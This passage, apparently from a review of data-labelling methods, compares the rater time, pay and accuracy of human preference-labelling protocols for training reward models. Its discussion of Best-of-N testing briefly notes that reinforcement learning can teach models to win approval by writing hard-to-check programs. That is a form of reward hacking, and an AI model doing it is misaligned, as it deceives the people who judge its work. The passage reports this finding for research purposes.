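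| Guidelines, search and AI assistance together | Reward-model score | The score rose by 3.2 points (Liu, Zeng and colleagues) | Several changes at once |
| Rubrics applied by an AI judge | Trained-model behaviour | Trained models scored higher on medical questions (Gunjal and colleagues) | People did not apply the rubrics |
| Marking errors in the text | Trained-model behaviour | People preferred the resulting answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | The training method changed too |
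| Labels from one AI judge | Trained-model behaviour | The win rate rose from 44% to 50% (Dubois and colleagues) | Human labels did better, at 55% |

None of these studies collected human labels for the same pairs under two protocols, trained a chat model on each set of labels in the same way, and checked the models' answers against gold labels. The error-marking experiments come closest to this design.

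Best-of-N sampling offers a cheaper first test because it doesn't require retraining the chat model. Researchers could train one reward model on hurried labels and another on careful labels for the same pairs. Both would then score the same 16 answers to each new prompt, which was about the best number to sample in *AlpacaFarm*. Experts would check each reward model's top-scoring answers for errors without knowing which model had picked them. The test would miss some problems, because a reward model can only choose from what the starting model already writes. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new ways to win approval, such as writing the hard-to-check programs in the study by Wen and colleagues.

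## What each protocol costs for the labels it yields

Until someone trains models on hurried and careful labels for the same pairs, developers have to choose a protocol on weaker evidence, and cost will often decide. The money spent on a slower protocol could instead pay for more prompts or second opinions. The best use of the money depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make.

### Time and pay per item

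Published rating times range from under a minute to nearly an hour. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 in-house annotators compare replies in conversations of three to five turns. Each judgment took just under a minute, and the annotators then spent about five more minutes explaining it aloud while watching a replay of their clicks. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) recommend 10 to 15 minutes for each pair of AI-written research reports, and the researchers flag any pair that a rater finishes in under three minutes.

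| Source | What the rater judges | Time per item | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Two short answers, about 280 characters each | About 43 seconds | $0.25 |
| He and colleagues | Two replies in a short conversation | Just under 1 minute, or about 6 with a spoken explanation | – |
| de Langis and colleagues | A prompt and two answers, 356 words in all | – | $0.30, including a tutorial |
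| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Two chat answers | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Jain and colleagues | One sentence to fact-check without AI help | About 2.4 minutes | – |
| Wen and colleagues | An argument about a passage of some 5,000 tokens | Up to 3 minutes | $1.50 to $3 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long answers about a document | 419 seconds, or 455 with marked spans | – |
| Wen and colleagues | A short program | Up to 10 minutes | $1 to $9 |
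| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Two research reports | 10 to 15 minutes (recommended) | – |
| Hwang and colleagues | Three research reports, ranked by an expert | 45 to 50 minutes | – |
| McAleese and colleagues | Code, reviewed by an experienced programmer | About 50 minutes | – |

Researchers rarely publish what it costs to write a rubric or to label a solution step by step, so neither has a row in the table. Rough calculations suggest that both can be expensive because they take so long. If a clinician needed two minutes to write each of HealthBench's 48,000 criteria, the full set would take 1,600 hours before anyone scored an answer. A rater who spends 30 seconds on each of ten steps needs five minutes for a solution whose final result takes seconds to check. At the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues offered experts,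 a 50-minute review would cost about $208.

### Why the table is not a price list

Reading time accounts for much of the difference between rows. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, reading alone would take about a minute and a half per pair. Raters in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues highlighted about 415 words per answer, so the answers were probably longer than that, and the raters also had a source document to read.

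The figures also measure different things. CH-Wang and colleagues excluded unusually long times, which might have been breaks. The figures for Wen and colleagues are time limits, and those for research reports are recommended times. The fact-checking figure is calculated from hourly output, so it includes the time new raters spent on the tutorial.

In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters produced 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave, while raters in the second wave averaged 14.2, and nine of the ten groups in that wave had AI assistance. The drop can't be attributed to assistance alone, because the second wave covered only sentences on which the AI was less confident. Harder sentences can't be the whole explanation either, because output was only 13.0 an hour in the third wave, which used the full set again. Three of the four groups in that wave had assistance, and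 timing records from the second wave show that every kind of assistance slowed raters down. The raters may also have become more careful with practice. The hourly averages don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

Claims that one scale is faster than another have the same problem. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. At those speeds, collecting five judgments for each of 1,000 paintings would take about 15 hours with comparisons and 38 with ratings. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparisons among eight participants, who had to read roughly twice as much text to compare captions as to rate one. Chat answers are much longer than captions, so the extra reading could easily cancel any time raters save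 by comparing.

The painting experts ranked more consistently with comparisons than with ratings, but they also spent far more time on comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report about 108 expert-hours for comparisons and 7 for ratings, mainly because the experts made over 9,000 comparisons and only about 750 ratings. The median comparison took 21 to 28 seconds, within the range for ratings (12 to 46 seconds).

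### What 40 hours of rating buys

At the speeds CH-Wang and colleagues recorded, 40 hours of paid rating would yield about 344 plain comparisons or 316 with marked spans. Losing those 28 comparisons is a small loss if the marks are useful.

Each of the 316 marked comparisons can also produce an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one: the original comparison, plus one rewrite for each of the 4.7 disliked spans in each of the two answers. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that this makes their protocol more than nine times faster per pair. They are right to warn against simply counting pairs, because the extra pairs from each answer added little to the trained model.

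They also say the extra marking time raised the score from 1612 to 1634. That comparison understates the difference, because both models learned from rewrites of marked answers. The relevant figure is the 169-point lead over the model trained on plain comparisons, though the training method may explain some of it.

Marking added relatively little time here because the raters already had so much to read. If it added the same 36 seconds to a one-minute comparison, raters would complete 1,500 pairs in 40 hours instead of 2,400. Shorter answers would probably need fewer marks, but a developer shouldn't assume that marking always adds only 9%.

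Other protocols reduce the number of items much more. If raters explain every one-minute judgment aloud, 40 hours yields about 400 judgments instead of 2,400. Research reports take 10 to 15 minutes per judgment, so with the minimum of three raters per pair, the same 40 hours covers only 53 to 80 pairs.

### One careful label or several quick ones

Seven one-minute labels cost about as much rater time as one seven-minute label. Suppose the careful label is right 85% of the time. If the quick raters make only random mistakes and each is right 70% of the time, their majority does slightly better. If 60% of them prefer a fluent wrong answer, it does much worse:

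| Kind of mistake | Each quick label is right | Majority of seven is right | One careful label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 87% | 85% |
| Shared | 40% | 29% | 85% |

With these numbers, careful labels are better value once about 4% of pairs produce the shared error. If careful labels are right only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to about 13%. The choice therefore depends heavily on how accurate careful labels are, which a developer can measure only with gold labels.

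The seven quick labels could also go to seven different pairs. When mistakes are random, this is usually better for training a reward model, because the model averages over similar pairs. By the earlier rule for close comparisons, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one. Seven single labels with 30% errors are therefore worth about 1.1 clean labels, compared with about 0.56 for a majority vote of seven such labels on one pair and about 0.49 for the careful label. Repeating labels makes more sense for a test set, where each verdict has to be right. Neither repeating quick labels nor spreading them across pairs corrects errors that raters share.

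In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues report that individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave, and that the majority of about 5.5 ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If every rater had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Pooling therefore achieved a little over a third of the gain that independent mistakes would have allowed, so many of the mistakes must have fallen on the same sentences. An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which would raise that share of the gain to about two-thirds.

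Results from the third wave were similar. Pooling about 3.6 ratings raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.8%, about a third of the gain expected from just three independent raters.

At first-wave speeds, 5.5 ratings take about 13 minutes of rater time per sentence, compared with 2.4 minutes for one. Using experienced raters may be a better way to improve accuracy than collecting more ratings. A single unassisted rater in the third wave was right 82.7% of the time, slightly more often than the first wave's majority vote if 80.6% is the correct figure for that vote. Some of that improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving.

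Paying raters a bonus for accuracy had less effect. With the bonus, unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. The bonus also seems to have made raters slower. It may have helped where the AI was wrong, since accuracy there rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.049).

### Costs beyond the rater's time

Researchers have to select and train raters before they can collect useful labels. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a test of 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. They therefore collected 850 test answers to recruit a team for 10,000 labels. The labels cost $3,000, or 30 cents each, of which the workers received 25 cents. A 20% platform fee would explain the difference.

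Training takes less time per label when raters stay longer. The annotators in the study by He and colleagues each completed 10 tutorial items and then made at least 100 judgments. The crowdworkers recruited by de Langis and colleagues saw two examples and two practice items before judging 10 pairs. A protocol that takes a day to learn therefore suits a small, stable team much better than hundreds of people who each stay for half an hour.

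A rubric also needs revision. If a developer discovers after 300 comparisons that a missing criterion matters, raters may have to judge all 300 again. Trying the rubric on 20 pairs first would limit the repeated work, though it won't reveal every problem. Varied scores also don't prove that the rubric was worth the money. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared rubric scores with preference judgments, points out that total scores can vary widely without separating better outputs from worse ones.

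Running an AI critic usually costs less than the human work. CH-Wang and colleagues call the cost of their AI rewrites negligible by comparison. Running Jain and colleagues' fact-checker 50 times per sentence costs more, but most of the human effort went into building and testing it. Trained people wrote example fact-checks for it to learn from, and the gold labels took at least 5,754 further judgments. Without the gold labels, the researchers could not have known that some displays made raters' judgments worse.

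Raters also have to read what the critic writes. Showing them search results alone slowed them down more than any other display, without a detectable gain in accuracy. A developer who pays raters by the hour therefore pays for the extra time even when the assistance doesn't make their labels more accurate.

Fatigue is harder to estimate. He et al. acknowledge that they didn't measure it with a workload survey. Times from a one-hour session may not hold for the seventh hour of a shift, especially for work as tedious as marking errors. The art study reports half as much disengagement with comparisons as with ratings, but this is very weak evidence because the difference is one excluded participant out of seven instead of two.

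A slower protocol also covers fewer prompts. If one prompt in 500 asks about a medicine for a child, 2,400 quick comparisons will include about five such prompts, while 344 careful ones will probably include one or none. The reward model might then be trained without any labels on the kind of question for which the developer wanted careful raters.

### Using the slow protocol only where it matters

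A developer can avoid some of this trade-off with a mixed design, which uses quick labels for most pairs and a slower protocol for the rest. Suppose 80% of pairs are easy, and both protocols get 90% of them right. On the other 20%, quick labels are right 40% of the time and careful ones 85%. Quick labels take one minute and careful ones take seven. With 40 hours, the choices are:

| Who gets the careful protocol | Pairs labelled | Labels that are right |
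|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 2,400 | 80% |
| All pairs | 343 | 89% |
| A random 20% of pairs | 1,091 | 82% |
| The hard 20% of pairs | 1,091 | 89% |

Sending the hard pairs to careful raters matches the accuracy of the slow protocol on three times as many pairs. If careful raters get a random fifth of the pairs instead, accuracy is only two percentage points higher than with quick labels. A mixed design is therefore worthwhile only if the developer can identify the hard pairs cheaply.

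In the fact-checking study, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to which sentences needed human ratings. At the first wave's speed, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence on all 1,918 sentences takes about 419 hours, and the majority verdict is right 80.6% of the time. Collecting them only on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure takes about 61 hours, or 108 at the second wave's slower pace. Replacing the AI's verdicts on those sentences with the human ratings raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 points. That is about 30 more correct verdicts, each requiring two to four rater-hours, which is reasonable for checking a child's medication dose but excessive for trivia.

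AI confidence was a much poorer guide in the later studies by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, where routing gained little or nothing. Disagreement among quick raters is another possible signal, but it misses cases where they all make the same error. The type of prompt is easier to check and doesn't depend on anyone's first impression. A developer can send every question about doses, legal deadlines or code that handles payments to the slow protocol, however confident the AI or the quick raters are. Sending a small random sample of the other pairs as well would show what this rule misses.

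Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a mixed design on a much larger scale. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, and AI models processed tens of millions more. Human labels for all 26 million pairs in the final dataset would have cost $2.6 million to $18 million, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the human-verified pairs, which made up a couple of percent of the data. That share may have been even smaller than the 500,000 limit suggests, because a team making 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months would have produced only about 80,000 to 120,000.

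Developers can also save raters' time by asking for fewer explanations or marked spans. In the study by He and colleagues, an AI model correctly predicted a person's judgments of helpfulness 53.7% of the time when its examples included that person's spoken explanations, and 50.1% of the time when the examples included only the judgments. Accuracy levelled off after about four examples. For this purpose, a developer could ask each rater to explain perhaps eight judgments, which takes 40 minutes, rather than all 100, which takes more than eight hours. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest asking raters to mark only the one or two spans they feel most strongly about, or to read one answer instead of two. They haven't tested either shortcut, and dropping the second answer might remove the careful reading that made the marks useful.
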